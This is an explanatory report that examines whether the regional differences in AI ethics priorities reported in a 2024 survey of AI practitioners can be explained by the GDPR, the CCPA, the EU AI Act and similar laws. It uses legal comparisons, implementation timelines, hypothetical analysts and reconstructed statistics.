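# Which AI ethics principles developers prioritise in different regions, and whether privacy and AI laws explain the differences

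## The principles, the claim about regional law, and what would test it

AI ethics principles are broad values, such as privacy, fairness or transparency, that AI systems are expected to respect. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published dozens of lists of these principles since 2016, but developers prioritise different ones. In a 2024 survey, practitioners in North America and Europe most often prioritised data protection and privacy, while those in other regions put democracy and the rule of law first and harm prevention second. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) suggests that regional law may be the reason, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the EU AI Act all promote privacy or transparency, while developers elsewhere seem to rely on standards meant to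 apply everywhere.

They inferred this from the match between the laws and the answers. The answers came from fewer than forty requirements analysts, the team members who write down what a system must do before anyone builds it. The claim about what "developers" prioritise is therefore based on a small group of people in one job.

### Nine principles and what each changes in a system

The survey's list of principles comes from *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* by Wörsdörfer (2023), one of the survey's three authors. He merged earlier guidelines with ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought in which the state sets the rules of the market but does not steer it. Baldwin and colleagues adopted the list because it covers what the other lists contain.

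Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked people to imagine a bank whose AI system predicts which loan applicants will repay and automatically rejects thousands of applications based on those predictions. Because the principles are abstract, the last column of the table below gives an example task for the people building such a system.

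| Principle | What it covers | A task it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human rights | People keep control over decisions that affect them, and a human can review what the system decides | Building a route by which a rejected applicant reaches a loan officer who can overturn the result |
| Data protection and privacy | People control their own data; builders collect little of it and allow correction and deletion | Choosing which questions to leave off the application form, and writing the code that deletes a record on request |
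| Harm prevention and beneficence | The system is robust, secure and reliable, and benefits people | Testing it on damaged or deliberately false applications, and preparing a manual fallback |
| Non-discrimination and freedom of privileges | No discrimination, manipulation or negative profiling, and as little algorithmic bias as possible | Comparing error rates between ethnic groups before release |
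| Fairness and justice | Fair data, design, outcomes and use, together with open access and fair competition | Checking that the past loans in the training data resemble today's applicants, and training the staff who will act on the scores |
| Transparency and explainability | People learn that an AI system made the decision, and why | Producing a plain-language reason for every refusal |
| Accountability and responsibility | Someone answers for the results, outsiders can check them and applicants can appeal | Logging each decision with the version of the model behind it, so that an auditor can reconstruct it |
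| Democracy and rule of law | Parliaments, courts and the public keep oversight, and affected people have a say | Consulting borrowers' groups before settling the approval rules, and keeping records that a court can use |
| Environmental and social responsibility | Lower energy use, emissions and electronic waste; attention to effects on workers and society | Choosing a smaller model if it predicts nearly as well |

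Some of the principles overlap. Human review falls under human rights and appeals fall under accountability, though a rejected applicant would hardly notice the difference. An analyst who worries that the system rejects too many women could choose either non-discrimination or fairness. Privacy has no such close overlap with another principle on the list, which may help it reach the top of a ranking regardless of local law.

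Two of the definitions also matter for the legal explanation. The definition of privacy includes support from strong privacy laws, and Wörsdörfer names the GDPR and the CCPA as models, so the principle and the laws partly overlap. He also describes the AI Act, then still a draft, as an attempt to protect democracy and the rule of law as well as people's safety. A European analyst who followed the Act closely would have had grounds to rank democracy high too, so the laws fit the ranking less closely than they first appear to.

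### Practitioners and their room for choice

A practitioner is anyone who helps build AI systems for a living, including programmers, data scientists, product managers, requirements analysts, testers and security staff. The term's meaning varies between studies. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023), an analysis of practitioners' awareness of ethics, also counts designers and uses "practitioner" and "developer" interchangeably. Baldwin and colleagues wrote separate questions for each job.

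Practitioners' priorities could matter because building a system involves choices that look technical but are partly ethical. Jakesch and colleagues give the example of a team tuning a system that detects disease. If the team sets it to miss as few cases as possible, more healthy people get false alarms, so the team has in effect judged a missed case to be worse than a false alarm.

Some evidence suggests that such preferences carry over into finished systems. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared the value judgments of humans and large language models (the systems behind chatbots). It found that the models' judgments were similar to those of AI practitioners, particularly on fairness, transparency and accountability. The similarity alone doesn't show whether the models got these values from developers' choices or from the text they were trained on.

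*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) reports that personal values influence development decisions, but organisations, economic pressure and outside regulation often constrain them. One respondent in a management role told Baldwin and colleagues that the job was mainly "building what the client requires". When someone in that position ranks the principles for a project, the ranking may reflect the client's priorities.

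### Familiarity, priority and practice

Familiarity is how well people say they know a principle, priority is how highly they rank it against others, and practice is how often they say they apply it. The same person can be high on one of these and low on another.

Ana, a hypothetical requirements analyst at a company that sells hiring software, rates her familiarity with data protection five out of five because she once took a course in privacy law. She ranks fairness as the most important principle in her current project and privacy as the fourth. But the company's requirements template has a compulsory page on personal data and nothing on bias, so she writes privacy requirements for every project and fairness requirements for perhaps one in five. A privacy law could easily have produced that template without changing Ana's priorities. The law's effect would then show up in a survey of practice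 but not in a survey of priorities.

Among Baldwin and colleagues' participants with AI development experience, Europeans reported the lowest familiarity with every principle except privacy. Yet they were more likely than people in other regions to say that they consider democracy and the rule of law in their work, the principle that analysts outside Europe and North America ranked first. Reported practice therefore partly reverses the regional pattern.

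Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies. They separate awareness (recognising that a value exists and matters) from knowledge (having the skills to act on it) and attitudes (how much people value it against other goals, such as speed to market). They found that people who recognise a value do not always prioritise it in daily work. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) gives some reasons for this. Practitioners who knew the principles struggled to apply them because guidance was vague, institutional support was limited and their organisations' incentives conflicted with the principles.

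The principles people prioritise change with the form of the question. Jakesch and colleagues gave the same people in the United States three tasks: choose five values out of twelve, rate the importance of single values in a scenario such as the bank's, and decide between two values in conflict. AI practitioners chose fairness among their top five more often than the general public did, but rated it less important than the public did when they judged it on its own. Timing can matter too. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), developers had to select five principles out of eight, and one participant said that all of them were surely important, "but at which stage?"

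### Rival explanations for a regional gap

A ranking shows what people put first but gives little idea why. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) cites this limitation to explain why it interviews practitioners about their reasoning instead. A regional gap could reflect law, but it could also reflect culture, clients, employers, job roles or chance. We can distinguish these explanations by asking what else should be true if each were contributing to the gap.

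If laws explain the regional differences, developers' priorities should follow legal coverage more closely than geography. A team in Kenya that builds an app for customers in the EU can fall under the GDPR, which applies to some organisations outside the EU. That team should have much the same priorities as a German team. Developers in a non-European country with a strict privacy law should also have priorities similar to those of European developers. Priorities should change when a new law takes effect, or shortly before, as companies prepare. For principles that the laws don't cover, priorities should differ little between regions.

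If culture explained the regional differences, they would predate the laws and persist between countries with similar laws. They would also appear among members of the public, who have no compliance work. Deng and colleagues cite a study of German practitioners in which the country's tradition of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, had helped establish ethical frameworks inside companies. Culture is hard to separate from law, because countries whose citizens care about privacy are presumably more likely to pass privacy laws. The evidence is also geographically uneven, since only nine of the 161 studies in the review had any participants from Asia.

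Perhaps developers' priorities depend on who their clients are. If so, a São Paulo team serving a hospital would share priorities with a team serving a hospital in Boston, but not with a team in its own office serving a games publisher. Some of this effect would come indirectly from law. For example, a German bank can write its own legal duties into a contract with a foreign supplier, whose staff then put privacy first because the client insists on it.

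If employer policy shapes developers' priorities, staff of one multinational in Toronto and Lagos would give similar answers, and both groups would differ from staff at other companies in the same cities. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in the United States and Britain often first became aware of responsible AI through company-wide policies and public discussion, whereas Europeans frequently mentioned EU rules. This gives some support to the employer-policy explanation in the United States and Britain, and to the legal explanation among the Europeans. However, a published policy is weak evidence of what staff do. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that companies often announce AI ethics principles but rarely give the responsible teams enough resources or power.

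Job role could produce a regional gap if one region's sample were mostly managers and another's mostly testers. The gap would then shrink or disappear when researchers compared people with the same job. The ranking avoids the simplest form of this problem because it came from requirements analysts alone, although an analyst in Texas and one in Nigeria may have the same title but do different work.

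The gap may also be due to chance. With so few respondents, a different handful of analysts from the same regions could have produced a different ranking. If so, repeating the survey would often not reproduce the original ranking.

Several of these can be true at once. A law might change employers' policies, which change the templates that analysts like Ana fill in. The law would still be a cause even if no analyst mentioned it.

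### Chance and confounding in a sample of twenty

A made-up example shows how researchers judge whether chance could plausibly explain a difference between regions. Ten practitioners in Europe and ten elsewhere are asked whether privacy is their top principle. Eight of the Europeans (80%) and four of the others (40%) say yes.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as this one if there were no real difference between the regions. Suppose we wrote the twenty answers on cards, shuffled them and dealt ten to each region. If we did this many times, a gap of 40 percentage points or more, in either direction, would turn up in about 17 deals out of 100, so the p-value is 0.17. This result is not statistically significant, which by convention requires a p-value below 0.05. That does not prove that the regions are alike, since a sample of twenty can easily miss a real difference.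 With the same percentages and a hundred people in each region, the p-value would be far below 0.001. A p-value of 0.17 also does not mean that there is a 17% chance that the regions are alike.

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample. At the usual 95% level, a standard method gives roughly 49% to 94% for the European share and 17% to 69% for the others. The interval for the gap between them runs from about −2 to +67 percentage points, so the true difference could be very large or zero.

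Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. At a threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty will look significant when there is no real effect. Baldwin and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003.

None of this deals with confounders, which are third factors that can make two things look causally linked when they are not. Suppose that eight of the ten Europeans and four of the ten others write hospital software, and the remaining eight people make games. Suppose also that everyone in hospital software puts privacy first and nobody in games does. The result is again 80% against 40%, but region explains nothing once sector is known, because people in the same sector give privacy the same priority in both regions. A hundred times as many respondents would shrink the p-value, but the difference would still come from sector.

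Jakesch and colleagues found that AI practitioners rated most values as less important than the general public did. The practitioner sample included fewer women and fewer black respondents, who tended to give higher ratings, and this difference accounted for about 15% of the gap.

Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing people in the same job and sector, or by randomly choosing who receives information about a law. Culture is harder to hold constant because it differs between regions along with the law. Researchers can partly address this by following the same companies before and after a law applies to them, or by comparing covered and uncovered companies in the same year.

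## What the GDPR, the CCPA, the EU AI Act and other laws require, and whom they reach

Whether privacy and AI laws explain the regional differences depends on what each law requires developers to do and which developers it covers. These laws mostly bind organisations rather than individual employees, so they usually affect an analyst indirectly, through templates like Ana's or a client's contract.

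### The GDPR

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and fewer fall on processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. In the earlier example of a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, the bank is the controller, and an outside company that runs the system for it is a processor.

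Before the bank trains a model on its past loans, it needs a lawful basis, which is one of six grounds such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. Companies that train models often rely on legitimate interests, and they must weigh those interests against the interests of the people the data describes. Data minimisation limits the bank to data that is relevant and necessary for its purpose. This is awkward for machine learning because a team often doesn't know which variables will help until it has tried them.

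Privacy by design means building these protections in from the planning stage and making the most protective settings the default. This duty falls on the controller, and the GDPR only encourages software producers to design their products with it in mind. The duty therefore affects a vendor's developers mainly through customers who won't buy a product that would put them in breach.

If a planned use of data is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. A bank planning automated loan scoring, for example, must use the assessment to describe the system, justify its use of the data, identify the risks to applicants and explain how it will reduce them.

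The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. For example, a bank can automate loan refusals only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. Applicants can normally ask for a person to intervene, and they can contest the decision. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

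Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The CCPA

California's law doesn't require a business to have a legal ground before it collects personal data, but residents can object to some uses afterwards. Since 2023, businesses have also had to limit their collection and use of data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose.

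The CCPA applies to for-profit companies that do business in California and either have annual revenue above about $26.6 million; buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 residents or households; or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. It mostly does not cover small start-ups, charities and public bodies. Residents can find out what data a business holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, stop its sale, and limit the use of sensitive details such as health or precise location. Employees and job applicants have had these rights since 2023.

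For AI developers, the most important part is a set of regulations on automated decision-making technology that the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) completed in September 2025. *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes this as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. The rules apply when a business uses it for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. The business must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

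Another law firm, Manatt, adds in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* that businesses must document a risk analysis before they use personal information in new high-risk ways. This requirement resembles the GDPR's impact assessment.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR and the CCPA apply because a system uses personal data, while the AI Act applies because of what the system does, even if it uses no personal data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while supporting innovation. It must also ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and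 environmental protection".

Article 1 states a purpose and doesn't give developers a task. The tasks come from later articles and grow with the risk:

- **Banned uses** include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High-risk systems** are either safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act (Annex III), such as hiring, credit and policing.
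- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, which must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, and tools that generate images, audio or text, whose output must carry a machine-readable mark.
- **Everything else**, such as a spam filter, has almost no duties under the Act.

The developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, have separate duties, mainly to document their models.

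A provider can argue that a system on the annex's list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk.

For a high-risk system, the bank's supplier would have to identify foreseeable risks and test the system against measures chosen in advance. It would have to check the training data for bias and make sure the data represents the people the system will judge. The system would have to log events automatically, and the supplier would have to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Human oversight means that the person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, override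 its output and stop it.

"Transparency" means different things in these laws. The high-risk rules mostly require the supplier to give its customer, here the bank, clear enough instructions for the bank to interpret the scores. The GDPR requires the bank to inform the applicant. So two analysts who both rank transparency first may have different tasks in mind.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is part of a package meant to simplify its digital rules. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU gave two main reasons: the technical standards needed for compliance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready on time. The deadline moved back by 16 months for high-risk systems listed in the annex and by a year for those in regulated products.

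The AI Act dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The California dates come from the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), except the 2027 deadline on older uses of data, which comes from Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025).

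| Date | Law | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | First bans; duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | CCPA | Risk assessments before new high-risk uses of data |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Bans on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
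| 1 January 2027 | CCPA | Rules on automated decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for hiring, credit and other listed uses |
| 31 December 2027 | CCPA | Risk assessments for uses that began before 2026 |
| 1 April 2028 | CCPA | First risk-assessment filings with the regulator |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

As of early December 2026, the AI Act's bans and transparency duties apply, but its detailed rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight do not yet. High-risk systems already on the market when those rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some may not have to comply for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

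The omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. Now they must take measures to support its development but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

Another change affects the balance between privacy and non-discrimination. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, developers often need to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, extends this permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems. They can use the data only if no other data, including synthetic data, would do, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision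 does not require most of them to look for bias.

The GDPR hasn't changed yet. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on amending it. The member states wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data while making it easier to train AI, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

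### Which principles the laws turn into duties

The next table compares the three laws with the survey's nine principles. "Duty" means the law requires at least some organisations to do something specific, "mention" means the law names the principle or a closely related concern without imposing a general duty, and "silence" means it does neither. The table gives the start date for any duty that begins after December 2026.

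| Principle | GDPR | CCPA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for human rights | Duty: human intervention in automated decisions | Duty from January 2027: opt-out or human appeal | Duty from December 2027: human oversight |
| Data protection and privacy | Duty: the law's main subject | Duty: the law's main subject | Duty, but narrow: no mass scraping of faces; otherwise the GDPR governs |
| Harm prevention and beneficence | Duty: data security and impact assessments | Duty: data security and risk assessments | Duty from December 2027: risk management, testing and robustness; bans already apply |
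| Non-discrimination and freedom of privileges | Mention: preamble warns of discriminatory effects | Mention: a harm that risk assessments can consider | Duty from December 2027: checks for bias |
| Fairness and justice | Duty: fair use of personal data | Silence on fair outcomes | Duty from December 2027: representative data |
| Transparency and explainability | Duty: notice and information about the logic | Duty: notice and access; explanations from January 2027 | Duty: disclosure and marking; instructions from December 2027 |
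| Accountability and responsibility | Duty: proof of compliance | Duty: documented risk assessments | Duty from December 2027: logs and documentation |
| Democracy and rule of law | Mention: limits on governments' exceptions | Silence | Mention: Article 1; duty from December 2027 only for some systems, such as those for courts and elections |
| Environmental and social responsibility | Silence | Silence | Mention: environment in Article 1; duty from December 2027 to tell workers about high-risk systems |

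All three laws require privacy and transparency, as they must if they explain developers' rankings. But they also require harm prevention and accountability, and the GDPR has required human intervention in automated decisions since 2018. A developer who ranked principles by what the law requires would have reason to put any of these near the top. The laws are therefore consistent with the North American and European answers, but also with several other rankings.

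The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first duties began in February 2025, so nobody who answered a survey in 2024 had to comply with it yet. It could have influenced them only through news, training or early preparation. California's rules on automated decisions weren't final in 2024 either. Any legal explanation of the 2024 answers therefore rests mainly on the GDPR and the CCPA's older consumer rights.

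### Reach beyond Europe and California

The GDPR applies to any organisation established in the EU, wherever it processes the data. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach.

The AI Act's reach is broader in one respect. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and also providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A company in Manila that screens job applications for a Dutch employer can fall under the Act even if the software never leaves the Philippines. Non-EU providers of high-risk systems will have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research or for military purposes, and most testing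 before a product reaches the market.

Laws differ even within the survey's European group, which combines the EU, the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. A London developer who sells only to British customers has to follow a GDPR-style privacy law but no general AI law.

The CCPA is a California law and does not apply to every business in North America. A large retailer in Toronto with many Californian customers may have to follow it, while a small firm in Ohio with local customers does not. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Around twenty states have passed their own, and Privacy World notes that California's and Colorado's rules for risk assessments differ materially. Canada has had a federal privacy law for businesses since the early 2000s, and Quebec added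 rules on automated decisions in 2023. North American developers who put privacy first may therefore be responding to quite different laws, or may not be responding to a law at all.

### Privacy and AI laws in the "other" countries

The comparison group outside Europe and North America also includes countries with privacy laws. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws worldwide by early 2023. Many of the newer laws borrow from the GDPR, an example of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This borrowing doesn't show whether firms also extend EU protections to their customers worldwide. The following countries all have a law that covers most private companies.

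| Country | Main privacy law | Rules on automated decisions | In force in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | General Data Protection Law, 2018 | Right to request a review | Yes, since 2020 |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act, 2023 | Right to human intervention, with exceptions | Yes, since 2023 |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Right not to be subject to them, with exceptions | Yes, since 2019 |
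| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013 | Limits on decisions based only on profiling | Yes, mostly since 2020 |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | No general right | No; under rules from November 2025, main duties start in May 2027 |
| China | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Right to an explanation and to refuse some decisions | Yes, since 2021 |
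| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act, 2011 | Right to an explanation and to refuse some decisions | Yes, with the automated-decision rules since March 2024 |

All seven laws can also apply to some foreign organisations. The delay between a law's passage and its duties was clearest in India, where developers had a new privacy law in 2024 but hardly any duties under it.

Some of these countries regulate AI directly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring and loan decisions. High-impact systems also need risk management, human oversight and, where technically feasible, explanations. As of late 2026, the EU's equivalent duties for high-risk uses are still a year away. China has had binding rules for recommendation algorithms since 2022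 and for public generative AI services since 2023.

Similar laws can put different amounts of pressure on companies. In Kenya, the regulator can fine a company at most five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR also sets a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but its maximum is whichever is higher, so a large company risks a far larger fine in Germany than in Kenya for the same violation. If laws explain the regional differences in developers' priorities, enforcement and penalties probably matter as well as the rules themselves.

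### A hiring tool built in Nairobi

Wanjiru, a hypothetical requirements analyst, works for a small software company in Nairobi. A German logistics firm has hired the company to build a tool that reads applications for warehouse jobs in Hamburg and ranks the applicants. A survey that grouped people by where they live would put Wanjiru outside Europe and North America.

The German firm decides why and how to use the applicants' data, so it is the controller and the GDPR applies to it in full. The Nairobi company runs the tool on the firm's behalf, so it is a processor. The GDPR may not bind it directly, since having an EU client isn't enough. But the German firm must sign a contract with it that passes on many of the GDPR's protections, including security measures and limits on what the Nairobi company does with the data. The German firm also needs a lawful way to send the data to Kenya, typically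 standard contract terms that the EU has approved.

These duties soon shape Wanjiru's requirements document. German applicants often attach a photograph, and some give their date of birth and marital status. The tool doesn't need any of these to judge whether someone can work in a warehouse, so she writes a requirement to remove them before ranking. She also describes the tool for the client's impact assessment. The client asks for a screen where recruiters can change a ranking after seeing the reasons for it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the ranking itself could count as an automated decision if recruiters simply follow it.

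The AI Act's main duties fall on the "provider", the company under whose name the tool is sold or used. If the Nairobi company sells the tool under its own brand, it is the provider, even though it has no office in the EU. If the German firm has the tool built and uses it under its own name, the German firm is the provider, and the Nairobi company must agree in writing to give the German firm the information and technical access it needs to comply.

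Either way the tool is high-risk, because employment is among the listed uses. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for these uses now start on 2 December 2027. If the client starts using the tool in March 2027 and its design never changes significantly, those duties may never apply to it. But the bans already apply. If the client asked for a feature that guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews, Wanjiru's company would have to refuse, because the European Commission's guidance treats recruitment as part of the workplace, where the ban applies.

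Kenya's Data Protection Act also applies, because the company is established in Kenya and processes the data there. The Act has its own rules on data minimisation, impact assessments and automated decisions. If the German firm used the tool to hire staff in Los Angeles and was large enough to meet the CCPA's tests, California's rules would also cover those applicants.

Wanjiru's colleague at the next desk is building an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs for Kenyan farmers. It stores each user's phone number and little else about them. The Kenyan Act covers this app, but the EU's and California's laws do not. A survey by region would put the two analysts in the same group, although the privacy work in their projects is very different.

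### What the legal explanation predicts

If laws explain how developers rank privacy, the regional gap should be smaller than a simple split between "regulated" and "unregulated" regions suggests, once we account for whom each law covers. Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and China all had general privacy laws in 2024, so developers there should also rank privacy fairly high. Indian developers with only domestic clients should rank it lower. If European developers still rank privacy far higher than developers in Brazil or Kenya do, the existence of a privacy law can't explain the difference. Stronger enforcement might, since European fines are much larger, but then privacy should rank highest at the companies that face the largest potential fines.

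If privacy laws explain the differences, North American developers whose employers fall under the CCPA should rank privacy higher than developers in states without a general privacy law. If both groups rank it equally high, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as customers' expectations or large employers' policies.

The rankings of democracy and the rule of law are harder to explain by law. Of the three laws, only the AI Act lists them among its aims, and its duties on them apply to only a few kinds of system. Being listed in the Act would favour a high ranking in Europe, not in the regions whose analysts put democracy first. If only duties matter, the laws give nobody much reason to put it first, so something else must explain that ranking. Universal standards might, but most developers in those regions probably also had a national privacy law to follow.

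Developers of high-risk systems for the EU market, wherever they live, should give harm prevention higher priority as December 2027 approaches. The postponement makes this easier to test. Companies that build hiring tools had expected to comply by August 2026, and some had presumably started to prepare. If legal deadlines drive priorities, those companies should have given harm prevention lower priority after the delay and should raise it again during 2027, while companies whose systems aren't high-risk should change little.

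If law explains the ranking, the clearest prediction is that developers like Wanjiru will change their priorities when they move from a hiring tool to a crop app, even though their country, employer and job stay the same.

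## The 2024 survey of 414 AI development staff

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) reports the survey behind the legal explanation. The researchers questioned each person once and compared the answers by region, job role, employer and gender, not by the laws that applied to people's projects. The survey therefore cannot show whether an analyst's priorities change when they move from a hiring tool to a crop app. The data can still show how large the regional differences are, how easily chance could have produced them and whether they extend beyond requirements analysts.

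That paper came out in August 2025. In December, Baldwin and colleagues released a revised version, retitled *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, that was still under review.

### Who took part

Baldwin and colleagues ran the survey in August and September 2024, just after the AI Act entered into force and several months before its first duties applied. They kept responses from 414 people in 43 countries. They recruited 276 of them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the other 138 through online forums such as Reddit, LinkedIn, Kaggle and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

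Prolific participants had to be adults, speak fluent English, use AI tools at least once a week, know common programming languages and have more than two years' work experience in a software-related industry. They earned an average of $12.58 an hour for taking part, while forum participants could enter a raffle for one of four $25 gift cards. Both are weak incentives for a software professional in Boston to complete a half-hour questionnaire, but $12.58 buys more in Lagos. The survey may therefore have attracted people at different career stages in different regions.

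Ghanavati's invitation on Hugging Face's forum, *Study with AI researchers and development team members*, asked for two years of work in software development or a related field. The paper gives a stricter condition for forum participants, two years of AI development or research. The invitation described the subject only as "AI development activities". The team deliberately left out the word "ethics" so that the survey wouldn't mainly attract people who already cared about the topic.

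Of the 411 people who gave a location, 201 were in North America and 118 in Europe. Baldwin and colleagues call the European group EU+EEA+UK, although 12 of its members were outside the EU, the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. The remaining 92 people included 43 in Africa, 25 in Central and South America, 16 in Asia, four in Australia and three in the Middle East.

"Other regions" in this survey therefore mostly means Africa and Latin America, and we can learn very little about Asia from the results. If many of the participants worked in Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, much of the comparison group also had to follow a privacy law.

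The use of English may have narrowed the regional differences. A developer in São Paulo who is comfortable answering a long survey in English is probably more likely than her colleagues to have foreign clients, and therefore foreign legal duties. Baldwin and colleagues removed nine forum participants who had written in other languages, and 24 people whose answers looked AI-generated because they were unusually long or very similar in length, vocabulary and grammar. They acknowledge that this second filter may have removed some real professionals. If people use a narrower range of words when writing in a second language, it may have removed more real professionals outside North America than within it.

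The regional results come mainly from the 307 participants who had experience developing AI. They included 142 developers (a category that also covers data scientists and software architects), 62 managers, 39 requirements analysts, 22 researchers, 20 testers and 13 security or privacy specialists. The analyst category also included product managers, so some of its members may spend more time on product decisions than on writing requirements.

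### What the analysts prioritised

Baldwin and colleagues asked the analysts which principles they prioritise when defining the requirements for an AI system. The table shows the published percentages.

| Principle | North America | EU+EEA+UK | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy | 66.67% (first) | 88.89% (first) | Third, no percentage given |
| Transparency and explainability | 53.33% (second) | 55.56% (second) | 25% (fifth) |
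| Democracy and rule of law | Below second | Below second | 62.5% (first) |
| Harm prevention and beneficence | Below second | Below second | 50% (second) |

Among the European analysts, 88.89% chose privacy and 55.56% chose transparency. These add up to more than 100%, so people must have been able to choose several principles. The percentages therefore show how many analysts put a principle among their priorities, not how many put it above all others, although privacy is described in the paper as the "top priority" of the 88.89%.

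The difference on democracy may also be smaller than the ranks suggest. Transparency came second in both North America and Europe, so democracy can't have scored higher than 53.33% in North America or 55.56% in Europe, but it could have scored nearly that much. From the ranks alone, the gap between Europe and the other regions could be anywhere from about 7 to 62.5 percentage points.

Baldwin and colleagues write only that the differences "may reflect" the influence of existing regulation, and they call for further research into how regulation and organisational culture shape ethical decisions.

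### How many analysts there were

The August version doesn't give the number of analysts in each region, but it can be worked out from the percentages. The figure of 53.33% needs a group whose size is a multiple of 15, the European figures need a multiple of 9, and 62.5% needs a multiple of 8. The smallest combination is 15, 9 and 8, which makes 32 analysts. The next smallest would make 40, but only 39 analysts had experience of developing AI. A total of 32 is plausible, since a related question about how often they include ethics in requirements documents had 34 answers.

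Privacy was therefore a priority for 10 of 15 analysts in North America and 8 of 9 in Europe. In the other regions, four of the eight analysts chose harm prevention and two chose transparency. Privacy ranked between these, so three analysts probably chose it. The count could be two or four only if there was a tie that the ranking didn't show.

The following intervals and p-values are calculations from these reconstructed counts, not results that Baldwin and colleagues published. The Wilson method, a way of calculating confidence intervals that works fairly well for small samples, gives these 95% intervals for the share of analysts who prioritise privacy:

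| Region | Analysts who chose privacy | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42% to 85% |
| EU+EEA+UK | 8 of 9 | 89% | 57% to 98% |
| Other regions | 3 of 8 (inferred) | 38% | 14% to 69% |

All three intervals overlap between 57% and 69%. This doesn't rule out a real difference, so it's better to test for one directly. Fisher's exact test does this by counting every possible deal in the card-shuffling method described earlier, instead of shuffling many times.

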